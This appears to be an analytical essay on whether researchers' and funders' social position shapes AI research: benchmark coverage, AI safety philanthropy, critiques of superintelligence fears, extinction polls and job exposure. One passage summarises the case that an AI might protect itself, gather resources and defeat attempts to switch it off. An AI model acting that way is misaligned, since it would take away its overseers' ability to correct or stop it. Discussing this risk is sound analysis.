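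General class interest doesn't explain these results well. Lawyers and managers are at least as privileged as programmers, so if researchers favoured work done by their own class, there should be many more tests of legal and managerial work. A desire to save employers money doesn't explain the results either. Wang and colleagues estimated total pay in each field by multiplying the number of workers by their typical salary, and management had one of the highest totals among the fields that benchmarks neglect.

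Programmers write the benchmarks, and they have produced thousands of tests that help developers automate programming. This weakens the possible reply that managers decide what to automate and prefer to spare themselves, because by the same reasoning we would expect programmers to have spared themselves too. Steve Woolgar's objection to interest explanations applies here, since a critic can find an interest to fit either result.

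Familiarity is a more plausible explanation. The people who build benchmarks know what a realistic programming task looks like and can tell whether an answer is any good, but few of them have drafted a contract or run a department. This resembles the limited-experience explanation, except that the relevant experience comes from their current job, so it would apply equally to a programmer whose mother was a cleaner and one whose mother was a judge. Recruiting more programmers from working-class homes would probably do little to correct it.

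Wang and colleagues attribute this to methodological convenience. They argue that researchers favour tasks that are easy to describe in words and whose results are easy to verify. SWE-bench, for example, gives an AI system a real problem from a software project and runs tests to check whether the system has fixed it. It is harder to check whether a manager handled a dispute well. Benchmarks also largely neglect interpersonal skills, which are important to both managers and carers. Those jobs differ greatly in pay and status, but in both there is often no correct answer for a computer to check.

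There may also be a strategic reason for the focus on programming. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system that can write software could use that software to do many other kinds of work, so progress in programming may be worth more than one would expect from the number of programmers.

Familiarity and convenience are hard to separate because programming is both familiar to researchers and easy to check. The best test would compare kinds of work that are only one of these. Payroll is fairly easy to check, but few AI researchers have done it, while deciding which features a program should have is familiar to them but hard to grade. More benchmarks for payroll than for choosing features would suggest that convenience matters more, and the reverse would suggest that familiarity does. Wang and colleagues don't report results at that level of detail, but they found that business and office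 work had better coverage of complex tasks than most fields outside computing, which slightly favours convenience as the explanation.

Convenience also depends on what researchers can afford. GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, has only 220 tasks but covers 47.8% of the categories of work that Wang and colleagues used, while SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks and covers 13%. All 43 benchmarks together cover 56.5%. Wang and colleagues note that tasks written by people, such as GDPval's, tend to involve a wider range of work than automatically generated ones but cost more to produce. Researchers can test AI on unfamiliar work if someone pays people who know that work to write the tasks and judge the answers.

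## Who pays for research on AI harms

Most philanthropic money for AI safety comes from Cari Tuna and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, who made his fortune as a co-founder of Facebook. They are the main donors to Coefficient Giving. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide from a platform for public grant proposals, puts Coefficient's AI safety grants at $409 million in 2025, nearly three-quarters of the giving it lists for that year. If its estimates for 2026 are right, the listed funders will give about $1.85 billion, more than three times the 2025 total, and Coefficient's share will fall to just over half. These totals are rough because some funders give through one another. Moskovitz also gives through other funds on the list.

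Most funding for research on other harms, including job loss, has come since late 2025. The table shows the main funders of both kinds of research. For multi-year pledges, the yearly figure is the pledge divided by the number of years.

| Funder | Source of the money | Amount per year | Pledged or granted | Harms funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (AI only) | Mostly Tuna and Moskovitz | $409m in 2025, about $1bn in 2026 | Grants for 2025, estimate for 2026 | Catastrophic risks from AI |
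| OpenAI Foundation | Shares in OpenAI | $41m in 2025, about $1bn in 2026 | Grants for 2025, approvals for 2026 | AI safety and security, economic effects (also pays for medical research) |
| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors it advises | $60m in 2025, $200m in 2026 | Grants for 2025, target for 2026 | Risks from advanced AI |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | $35m in 2025, $64m in 2026 | Recommended grants | Mostly extinction risk from AI |
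| Schmidt Sciences (AI safety only) | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10m in 2025, about $20m in 2026 | Grants for 2025, estimate for 2026 | Unsafe or untrustworthy AI systems |
| Alignment Project | UK AI Security Institute, AI companies, philanthropies | Over £27m in total, no stated period | Pooled fund | Misaligned AI |
| AI Forge | US government research agencies | About $1.5m per award | Open call | Unreliable or uncontrollable AI |
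| Humanity AI | Ten US foundations | $100m | Pledge | Harms in five areas, including labour |
| Raise Us | AI companies, other employers, foundations | $100m if spent over five years | Pledge | Job loss |

The two government programmes in the table pay outside researchers. Government institutes also employ their own researchers, so the table understates public spending. The Alignment Project's funding is only partly public, since its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft.

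### Pledges and payments

Humanity AI and Raise Us have each announced $500 million, but these sums are hard to compare with Coefficient's grants. Humanity AI's pledge covers five years and five areas: democracy, education, culture, labour and security. The MacArthur Foundation, one of its ten members, says each foundation will make grants in one or more of these areas. If they divided the money equally across areas and years, labour would get $20 million a year, about a fiftieth of what Coefficient expects to spend on AI in 2026.

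Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* shows that $10 million of the $18 million in Humanity AI's first grant announcement was for a future open call, which left $8 million for 12 organisations. Ten of them, including DAIR, got $500,000 each. Only two of those ten grants, to the AI Now Institute and TechEquity, mention labour or shared prosperity in their descriptions. The member foundations also make their own grants towards the $500 million, so the pooled fund doesn't include everything they have spent.

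Raise Us aims to raise $1 billion in "multi-year commitments" and had secured over half by June, according to Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026). It has no published end date, but $500 million would come to $100 million a year over five years, or $167 million over three. Most of the money will pay for pilot programmes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big companies aim to ease AI transition for American workers* (2026). In Maryland, for example, recent high-school graduates will spend a year working in fields with staff shortages, such as healthcare. Raise Us plans to measure whether its pilots lead to good jobs, so it will produce some research, but it is mainly a fund for helping workers.

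The OpenAI Foundation has the largest gap between wealth and grants. It held assets of about $167 billion at the end of 2025 and gave away about $41 million that year, or roughly $1 for every $4,000 it held, though it had little time to give more after restructuring in October. Almost all the money probably went to community groups. OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* records grants of $40.5 million to 208 of them that December, and Fortune (2026) lists the purposes as AI literacy, civic life and economic opportunity.

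The foundation's giving has since grown quickly. *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese report on its tax filing, says the foundation approved $1 billion in grants in eight months and has paid out several hundred million. Much of this is for medical research. In June, the foundation said it was finalising over $130 million in safety and security grants, but as of November it had not published a list of them. It has also committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to what it calls AI resilience, but *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026) gives no period for this, so we can't calculate a yearly figure.

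### How grants shape topics

A funder can influence what people study before it accepts or rejects a proposal. In early 2025, Coefficient Giving's technical safety team published a call for proposals that described the research it wanted. The organization's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) credits the call with helping the team make over 200 grants that year, worth $157 million in total, up from $46 million the year before. Anyone who read the call could have chosen a project, or redescribed an old one, to fit what the team wanted to fund.

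Some calls for applications exclude topics outright. Project Tailwind, which Coefficient launched in September 2026 to find people who want to start AI safety organisations, automatically filters out submissions unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. Someone who wanted to start a research group on warehouse injuries would have to look elsewhere.

Grantmakers also change the proposals they receive. They may ask an applicant to expand one line of work and shrink another, or make half the money depend on early results. One of Coefficient's grantmakers has written that he spends most of his time trying to get better proposals, by writing calls for them, pitching research agendas to people and steering applicants. The studies of NIH funding could not have detected this influence because they began with applications scientists had already submitted.

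Coefficient Giving now often starts with a project and looks for someone to run it. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, one of its team leaders describes how staff identify a gap in the field, recruit a founder to fill it and help the new organisation grow. The team closed a call for proposals to free up staff time for this work. Coefficient's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) announces $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, which is 20 times as much as Humanity AI's first 12 recipients received in total.

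A former Coefficient grantmaker estimated in March 2026 that only 30 to 60 people worldwide worked full-time on investigating and recommending AI safety grants. When the team leader named four colleagues to show that Coefficient hires people straight from university, a reader replied that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford. Where they studied doesn't establish what jobs their parents had, and four people are too small a sample to describe grantmakers in general.

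Applicants without connections mostly have access to small grants. Manifund reports that four of the larger funders, which together may give $650 million in 2026, had no open application for AI safety work in November. They are Longview, the OpenAI Foundation and two European nonprofits, Macroscopic and Astralis. BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, has a 15-minute application for its "rapid grants" and usually decides within about five days, but those grants have averaged about $3,000. Project Tailwind is an exception, since anyone can express interest and the funding can exceed $20 million.

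Funders also affect salaries. Coefficient encourages its grantees to budget for higher pay so that they can compete with AI companies, where some safety staff could earn millions of dollars a year, according to Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger. Higher pay could widen access to AI safety, because people with no savings can more easily change careers if the new job pays well. But it could also draw researchers away from harms whose funders have less money, since an organisation with $500,000 from Humanity AI can't employ many people at those salaries.

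A group with several funders can still depend on them. FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, raised over $30 million in 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among its main supporters. FAR.AI would still have the others if one withdrew, but if all of them lost interest in a topic, it would be in much the same position as Maria, the invented researcher whose nonprofit depends on a single foundation. FAR.AI also sits on a panel that advises SFF on disputed grants but can't decide them.

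### How many papers depend on safety funders

Papers usually name their funders, so counting these acknowledgements gives a rough measure of each funder's reach. Among the safety papers at three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019, 120 credited Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient. The next most credited philanthropic funders were the Long-Term Future Fund, with 10 papers, and the Future of Life Institute, with 8.

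Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, dominated the philanthropic funding of these papers, but the 120 papers are only about 5% of the roughly 2,300 with available text. About one in six of the 2026 papers had a link to any of the safety organisations or funders in the count. Universities, public science agencies and companies outside that list probably paid for most of the others. Many of the people who publish on AI safety would still have jobs if Coefficient Giving closed.

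The count misses indirect funding. MATS was the leading organisation behind 48 papers, more than any other, and it grew from a side project that received $250,000 from Open Philanthropy in 2019. A fellow who thanks MATS may not think to thank its donors. Researchers also copy topics from papers they admire, so a funder can influence people it has never paid. Still, the acknowledgements don't support the idea that a few rich donors decide what most safety researchers study.

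### Shared class, private wealth and cause prioritisation

People who say that funders skew AI research can mean different things. They may mean that funders belong to the same class as the researchers and so overlook the same harms. They may mean that funders avoid research that threatens their wealth. Or they may object to cause prioritisation, a method that someone from any class could use.

The claim about shared class describes Coefficient's staff better than it describes the donors. The staff are educated professionals, and Berger notes that some of the people he tries to hire are also considering safety jobs at AI companies. Moskovitz and Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, are far richer than the researchers they fund, and on a Marxist account an owner of companies and a salaried researcher belong to different classes.

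Coefficient's spending on malaria is evidence that wealth and education don't blind funders to poor people's problems. It has set aside $175 million in 2026 for programmes recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator that concentrates on health in poor countries. Coefficient also paid for late-stage trials of a malaria vaccine, and Berger claims that its global health grants have saved over 100,000 lives. Many of the people who benefit are much poorer than the American workers whom critics of AI safety often have in mind.

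Cause prioritisation explains this spending more easily. Berger describes trying to equalise marginal returns, which means moving money between problems until the last dollar spent on each does about the same amount of good. Under this method, a problem should get more money when other funders abandon it. GiveWell says cuts to government aid in 2025 increased the need for donations, and Coefficient then increased its commitment.

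Berger's own change of mind also fits. He spent most of his career at Coefficient on global health and American policy, and at first doubted that AI risks were as important as his colleagues thought. He became more worried as AI kept improving faster than he had expected, and nothing suggests that his class position changed during that time.

Cause prioritisation has a harder time explaining spending on AI safety, because the method favours neglected problems and AI safety is becoming less neglected. Coefficient expects a wave of new donors, yet it is more than doubling its own spending. Its stated reasons are consistent with the method, since it now expects transformative AI sooner and thinks there is more useful work to fund. But if greater urgency can always outweigh lower neglect, it is hard to say what spending pattern would count against the explanation. Steve Woolgar made much the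 same complaint about explanations based on class interests.

Coefficient's spending on malaria suggests that it cares about poor people, but it could still overlook harms AI does to them that nobody has counted. Its AI programme concentrates on catastrophes. Its health programme can rely on decades of statistics about who dies of what, but there are no comparable statistics on content moderators with trauma.

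### Why AI companies pay for work on job loss

If funders protect their wealth, AI companies should avoid paying for research on the damage their products do. In its simplest form, this prediction is now false for job loss. Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation are the main partners in Raise Us. Siddarth and Zaremba's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* explains that the OpenAI Foundation has also committed an initial $250 million to work on the economic effects of AI. *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announces grants from OpenAI itself for 14 outside projects.

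A better version of the claim is that companies will pay for remedies that cost them little. Retraining lets an AI company keep selling the software that displaced the worker, whereas a tax on its profits would hurt it more. Some of the spending fits this claim. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI join $500 million AI jobs push* reports that Meta is putting $115 million into training that guarantees a job in a data centre, where Meta needs workers anyway. It also cites a study of 23 million people in federal training programmes, which found that retraining rarely moved them into jobs less exposed to automation.

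However, Siddarth and Zaremba say the foundation wants to explore higher taxes on capital, levies on windfall profits and public wealth funds, and to give workers a say in how employers use AI. Harry Holzer, an economist on a policy commission funded by Google, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that members would not hesitate to discuss taxing excess profits. The policy lab at Raise Us will take no corporate money. It is too early to say whether the funders will pay for serious trials of policies that would cost them money.

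Two of the 23 advisers to Raise Us lead workers' organisations: Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, and Ai-jen Poo of the National Domestic Workers Alliance. Most of the others come from business, universities or philanthropy. Raise Us has more labour representation than most AI safety funders, but the two labour leaders are a small minority on its board, and the board's role is advisory.

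The OpenAI Foundation has a direct financial conflict of interest. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) shows that the foundation's wealth consists of $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more. A 1% fall in the value of these holdings would cost it $1.67 billion, more than it promised in March to invest over the following year. Its staff may well fund research that embarrasses OpenAI, but such research could lower the value of the shares that fund it.

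Some other funders guard against this sort of conflict. Astralis accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient and Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, invest in some AI companies, but by default they give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that they don't profit from policies they support.

Tallinn's priorities don't fit well with the claim about wealth. He led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, in which Moskovitz also invested. Yet Tallinn wants SFF to support speed limits on AI development, laws that make developers liable for harm, and ways to switch AI systems off. Strict regulation can sometimes protect established companies from competitors, but a speed limit would probably reduce what Anthropic could earn, so the wish to protect his investment seems a poor explanation of what he funds.

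The conflict could spread. An Anthropic employee has estimated that the company's founders, employees and sympathetic investors may eventually give away $100 billion to $200 billion, and warned that the money would come with a strong bias towards Anthropic. The founders' pledges aren't legally binding, and the estimate depends partly on the company's future value.

### Whether money changes what people study

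Funders may pick people who already share their priorities, in which case the grants would match the funders' interests without changing anyone's research. To separate the two, an investigator could compare applicants who narrowly won funding with similar applicants who narrowly missed it. If F₁ and F₂ are the shares of the funded group's papers on the funder's topics before and after the decision, and U₁ and U₂ are the same shares for the unfunded group, the effect of the money is:

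(F₂ − F₁) − (U₂ − U₁)

Suppose the funded group's share rises from 30% to 60% and the unfunded group's from 30% to 45%. The money would then account for 15 points of the funded group's 30-point rise, and the other 15 would have happened anyway. Manifund makes such a study possible on a small scale because its proposals are public, including the unfunded ones.

Without that kind of comparison, we have to rely on what happened when funders arrived or left, and the timing is often unhelpful. Safety papers at the three conferences increased from 101 in 2023 to 370 in 2024, before Coefficient published its call for technical proposals, so the call can't have caused that growth, though it may have helped sustain it.

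In November 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, ending the Future Fund, one of the largest funders of AI safety at the time. The number of safety papers roughly doubled the next year. But OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month as the collapse, and the sudden interest in language models could have hidden a large effect of the lost funding.

The decline of the Long-Term Future Fund might be easier to study. It made 100 to 200 grants a year until 2024, often to individuals, then only 20 in 2025, and closed in August 2026. If its grants had kept people working on particular topics, some recipients should have changed topics or left the field as the funding declined. Researchers would need to track each recipient, since many could have found money elsewhere.

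There is better evidence that grants bring people into AI safety. Coefficient gave $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. It approved the grant 12 days after their first conversation. The early grant to MATS supported a programme that began with five fellows. MATS now reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Some would have found such jobs without the programme, since MATS selects people who already want them.

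It is harder to find a case in which a funder moved researchers from one AI harm to another. The closest may be Epoch AI, a research group known for tracking AI progress. It is adding programmes on the economics of AI while Coefficient provides it with $68 million over three years. Coefficient says it encouraged Epoch to make bigger plans, but does not say whether it suggested the economics programmes.

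## Whether fear of superintelligence reflects the standing of those who hold it

The largest AI safety funders mostly pay for work on catastrophic risks, including superintelligence, which is AI that greatly outperforms people at almost everything. Critics have long suspected that fear of superintelligence has more to do with the people who feel it than with the machines.

### Crawford, Chiang and Cave

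Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, linked fear of superintelligence to social standing in her 2016 New York Times article *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*. She wrote that the loudest voices on superintelligence were "affluent white men", and that for them the biggest threat was perhaps an "artificially intelligent apex predator". She complained that warnings from people such as Elon Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars, while developers were already building racism and sexism into everyday software.

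In this version of the argument, rich people who have no reason to worry about the police, the rent or a biased hiring program face fewer immediate dangers, so a remote one can become their main concern. This can happen even if they fear machines no more than anyone else does.

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) explained fear of superintelligence as projection. Elon Musk had described an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang thought technologists found this plausible because their own companies already pursued one goal regardless of the consequences. He wrote that they had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". He accepted that the fear was probably genuine, but was more worried about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon. His argument is about people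 who own and run companies, so it applies much better to Musk than to a young researcher living on a stipend.

*The Problem with Intelligence* (Cave, 2020) sets out in five steps the most developed argument that fear of superintelligence reflects social rank. Stephen Cave, a philosopher at Cambridge, argued that elites have long used their supposed intelligence to justify their power, so they have the most to lose from a machine more intelligent than they are.

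| Step | Kind of claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Powerful groups in the West justified ruling others by claiming to be more intelligent | Historical | Strong, though the idea was often out of favour |
| 2. This idea still influences how people think | Partly historical, partly psychological | Some, from studies of bias about who is clever |
| 3. People influenced by it expect a more intelligent machine to dominate them | Psychological | Untested |
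| 4. Affluent white men fear this most because the idea supports their position | Psychological | Untested |
| 5. People whom this elite already oppresses may be less concerned | Prediction | Polls can test it |

Cave supports the first step with many historical examples. Aristotle held that people who lack reason are slaves by nature, and European colonizers later made similar claims about the peoples they conquered. In the First World War, American psychologists gave intelligence tests to 1.75 million army recruits. One of the psychologists, Carl Brigham, used the results to rank European "races" above Black Americans, and went on to create the SAT, a college entrance test. He later admitted that his racial analysis was baseless. Cave acknowledges that for most of the two thousand years after Aristotle, Europeans put more weight on piety and noble birth than on intelligence.

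The third step is weaker because Cave's history concerns who deserves to rule, while the usual case for fearing superintelligence concerns who would be able to. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises that case as follows. Developers struggle to specify what they want an AI to do, and almost any goal gives an AI a reason to protect itself and acquire resources. If it could also improve its own abilities, it might become capable enough to defeat attempts to switch it off. Someone could accept all of this while believing that intelligence confers no right to anything.

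The third and fourth steps are also in tension. If all of Western culture has absorbed the idea that the clever should rule, then cleaners and professors should both fear clever machines. Cave's argument works only if a threat to one's rank matters more than this shared belief, and he gives no evidence that it does. One could just as easily predict that people who are proud of their intelligence would feel sure they could control a machine.

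### Who fears extinction

The best recent test is a spring poll in which YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American adults how concerned they were, if at all, that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth".

| Group | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 16% | 45% | 16% |
| Women | 20% | 46% | 20% |
| White | 14% | 43% | 16% |
| Black | 25% | 45% | 22% |
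| Hispanic | 27% | 47% | 26% |
| No college degree | 20% | 46% | 22% |
| College degree | 14% | 43% | 10% |
| Family income under $50,000 | 22% | 49% | 20% |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 14% | 44% | 14% |
| $100,000 or more | 15% | 43% | 11% |

Contrary to Cave's prediction, affluent, educated and white Americans were, if anything, less concerned than others, and men and women hardly differed. Poorer people were also more often unsure, but among those who gave an opinion, about 61% of people with family incomes under $50,000 were concerned, compared with 48% of those with $100,000 or more.

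YouGov recruited its small sample from volunteers. After allowing for the weighting, the racial gaps in strong concern are unlikely to be due to chance, but the gaps by income and education are borderline. The published tables also don't separate race from income. They still show that fear of extinction isn't mainly a preoccupation of the rich.

Richer and poorer respondents had similar expectations of AI. About 58% of those with family incomes of $100,000 or more thought AI already was, or was at least somewhat likely to become, more intelligent than people, compared with 56% of those with incomes under $50,000. If the prospect of losing their place at the top frightened richer respondents, they should have been more concerned about extinction than poorer people with the same expectations.

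If Crawford's version is right, by contrast, comfortable people should rank extinction higher among their worries than other people do. YouGov asked about other harms on the same scale, so a rough test is possible.

| Harm | Very concerned, income under $50,000 | Very concerned, income $100,000 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading deepfakes | 59% | 72% |
| AI replacing human jobs | 50% | 41% |
| AI ending the human race | 22% | 15% |

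Extinction came well below the other two harms for both groups, and the gap was no smaller in the richer group. But an income of $100,000 doesn't make someone part of the technology elite. A national poll includes hardly any of the people Crawford had in mind, so her explanation could still be right about them.

Poorer Americans may also have been expressing general distrust of AI. When the Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) asked about AI's effects on daily life, 59% of people with household incomes under $50,000 expected more harm than good, compared with 30% of those with incomes over $200,000. Someone who expects AI to make life worse may say yes to a question about extinction without having any view on superintelligence, which YouGov's question did not mention.

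The share of people who appear worried depends heavily on the question asked. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) found that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. In September, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported that 63% feared it could, and the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. It is therefore safer to compare groups within one poll than to compare results across polls.

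Politics has recently made more difference than class to who worries about AI ending humanity. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were worried rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. The class makeup of American liberals can't have changed enough in three years to explain this.

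### Experts and public figures

Most AI experts are highly educated professionals, yet they disagree sharply about the risk of extinction from AI. Only 3.4% of the AI researchers in the London survey named existential risk as their main worry. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 experts how far they agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57.

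The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Of all the experts, 63% knew no more than the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as survival and resources. Reading the arguments may persuade people, or people who are already worried may read more. Only about one in ten of those contacted replied, and the safety group had around ten members, mostly from a single fellowship. Still, a difference this large between people with similar education is hard to attribute to their present class.

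The people who publicly warn about extinction are a more varied group than in 2016. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Party theorists are also an elite, but they don't run Silicon Valley companies, and Cave's history is about the West. In the United States, Common Dreams quotes Senator Chris Van Hollen, a political insider who answers to voters, calling for mandatory safeguards and testing to stop AI from doing "grave harm".

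Crawford may still have been right that the loudest voices were those of affluent white men, since millions of poorer Americans can share a fear without writing books or speaking at conferences about it. But prominent sceptics can be just as privileged. Swoboda and colleagues cite Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who was then an executive at Meta, as someone who wanted attention to go to current problems instead. If affluent white men lead both sides, their affluence doesn't explain which side they take.

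### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

Even if Cave is right about why some people fear superintelligence, it wouldn't follow that superintelligence is safe. Rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy.

*Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), a reply to Chiang, argues that an AI that pursued its goal ruthlessly would resemble some companies, but that this doesn't make such an AI impossible. Fusion plants would resemble stars, but nobody concludes from this that engineers will never build one. The resemblance to companies could even make the danger more credible. If companies made up of people with consciences can pursue profit without asking whether they should, they may well build machines that behave the same way.

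Chiang had other reasons for doubt. He thought superintelligence was too poorly defined to predict, and noted that the methods behind the best Go-playing program were useless in a kitchen. These arguments are about AI, so they deserve an answer on their own terms, although AI has advanced a lot since he made them.

The origin of a belief does matter when we use the fact that people hold it as evidence. Most of us can't assess the technical case for extinction risk, so we rely partly on the fact that experts are worried. In terms of odds, the effect of a warning is:

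odds after the warning = odds before × P(warning if the risk is real) / P(warning if it isn't)

Suppose, using invented figures, that we initially give the risk a 5% chance of being real, or odds of 1 to 19. If experts would warn us 60% of the time when the risk was real and 20% of the time when it wasn't, their warning triples the odds and raises the probability to about 14%. But if anxiety about their own standing would lead them to warn us 60% of the time in either case, the warning isn't evidence either way, and the probability stays at 5%. A discreditable motive can make the warning worthless as evidence, but it can't reduce the probability below what the other evidence supports.

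The influence of social standing on judgement matters more for superintelligence than for many other risks because there are no past cases to check judgements against. Field notes that two prominent researchers, Roman Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun, put the chance of catastrophe at 99% and effectively zero respectively. Both estimates rest heavily on judgement, so whatever influences that judgement deserves scrutiny, including among people who dismiss the risk. An engineer whose shares depend on fast AI progress has at least as strong a motive to feel calm about the risk as a professor has to be alarmed by it.

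The origin of a fear also matters when it explains why nobody examined a rival risk. If researchers chose to study superintelligence because it frightened people like them, their findings about it could still be correct. But their silence about other harms should not reassure us, since they would have been silent whether or not those harms were serious.

If class explains why researchers who fear superintelligence neglect a harm, we would expect researchers who don't share that fear to give it more attention. This isn't clearly true of harm to work and wages, since AI ethics researchers, who are often critical of extinction talk, also publish little on the subject.

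### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Crawford called worry about superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems" with AI, and many people have since repeated the charge. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, mentions a *Washington Post* article from the following week about how "elite schools like Stanford" had become fixated on the subject.

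Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument in two premises. The first is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies direct attention to the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The second is that these effects distract people from present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the claims that talk of extinction benefits AI companies or distracts from present harms. They argue that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the surge in investment, and that executives dominated policy debates in the tobacco and energy industries without any talk of extinction. They also note that California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks in 2024 but signed several on deepfakes. They concede that talk of extinction could distract in particular cases. One of them, Risto Uuk, works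 for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, so he has a stake in the answer. Their examples are also selective, since we can't tell from a few deepfake laws how many others would have passed if extinction had received less attention.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) provide experimental evidence on part of this question in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a catastrophic threat, a second read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ between groups.

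Participants then rated various outcomes. In the third and largest experiment, they rated whether AI could cause each outcome, how likely it was within ten years and how much it would matter. The table shows how the catastrophic headlines changed the ratings compared with the control group.

| Rating | Scale | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
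| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Reading about catastrophe made people take catastrophe more seriously, and mostly did not make them take bias or job loss less seriously. The exception was that the rated impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points. Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, and after correction for this the fall just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). It did not reappear in the third experiment. The two estimates average to a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, so any effect is probably small. Hoes doesn't seem to have wanted to find so little effect, since *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes her describing the existential worries as "sci-fi doom".

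These experiments test the public's attention in the few minutes after reading, not after years of news coverage. They also provide little evidence about research budgets. A participant can rate every harm ten out of ten, but a foundation can't spend the same million dollars on both extinction risk and the study of wages, and a doctoral student can write only one thesis. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), similarly concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't settle its effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

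Even among the public, worry about extinction seems to have little effect on priorities. In the poll by The Argument, only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but left AI off their list. A fear that voters rank so low is unlikely by itself to displace job loss or discrimination from the political agenda. If distraction happens, it is more likely among the few hundred people who run foundations, ministries and laboratories, whom Hoes and Gilardi did not study.

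Funding totals are the closest available evidence about donors. Spending on catastrophic risks and pledges for work on job loss have both grown quickly since late 2025, which counts against the simplest version of the claim, that one must shrink as the other grows. But the totals don't show what the same donors would have funded if nobody had warned them about extinction. A public research agency with a fixed budget would provide a better test. If it added a programme on catastrophic risks, an investigator could check which other programmes lost money and whether those programmes studied harms to poorer people.

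## Job loss in offices and in manual work

Cave linked two worries about AI to the standing of the professional class. One is the fear of superintelligence, and the other is that AI will take the jobs of lawyers, journalists and scientists. He argued that intelligence has long been the main marker of the professional elite, so when people call a machine intelligent, they naturally expect it to displace professionals. He accepted that this worry could be partly justified, but asked whether concern for professionals was proportionate, because research suggested that AI was much more likely to affect people who were already marginalised.

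His comparison mixes different harms. Much of the research he cited was about biased search results, policing and automated welfare decisions, which can hurt poor people without anyone losing a job. To judge whether people worry too much about professionals' jobs, we need to compare professionals with other workers whose jobs are at risk. "White-collar" is too broad a category for this because it covers both lawyers and their receptionists.

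### Professionals and clerks

The United States has 56.9 million professionals and managers and 17.8 million office and administrative support workers, according to Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* The second group, which includes secretaries, clerks and most call-centre staff, has the highest average exposure score of any major group of occupations. The score estimates the share of tasks that AI could speed up, and averages 0.525 for this group and 0.400 for professionals and managers.

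Clerical workers also earn much less. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) puts average pay in office and administrative support at $51,560 in May 2025, about a quarter below the average for all workers. The 2.6 million customer service representatives averaged $46,590. Managers averaged $145,260, and people in business and finance $95,230.

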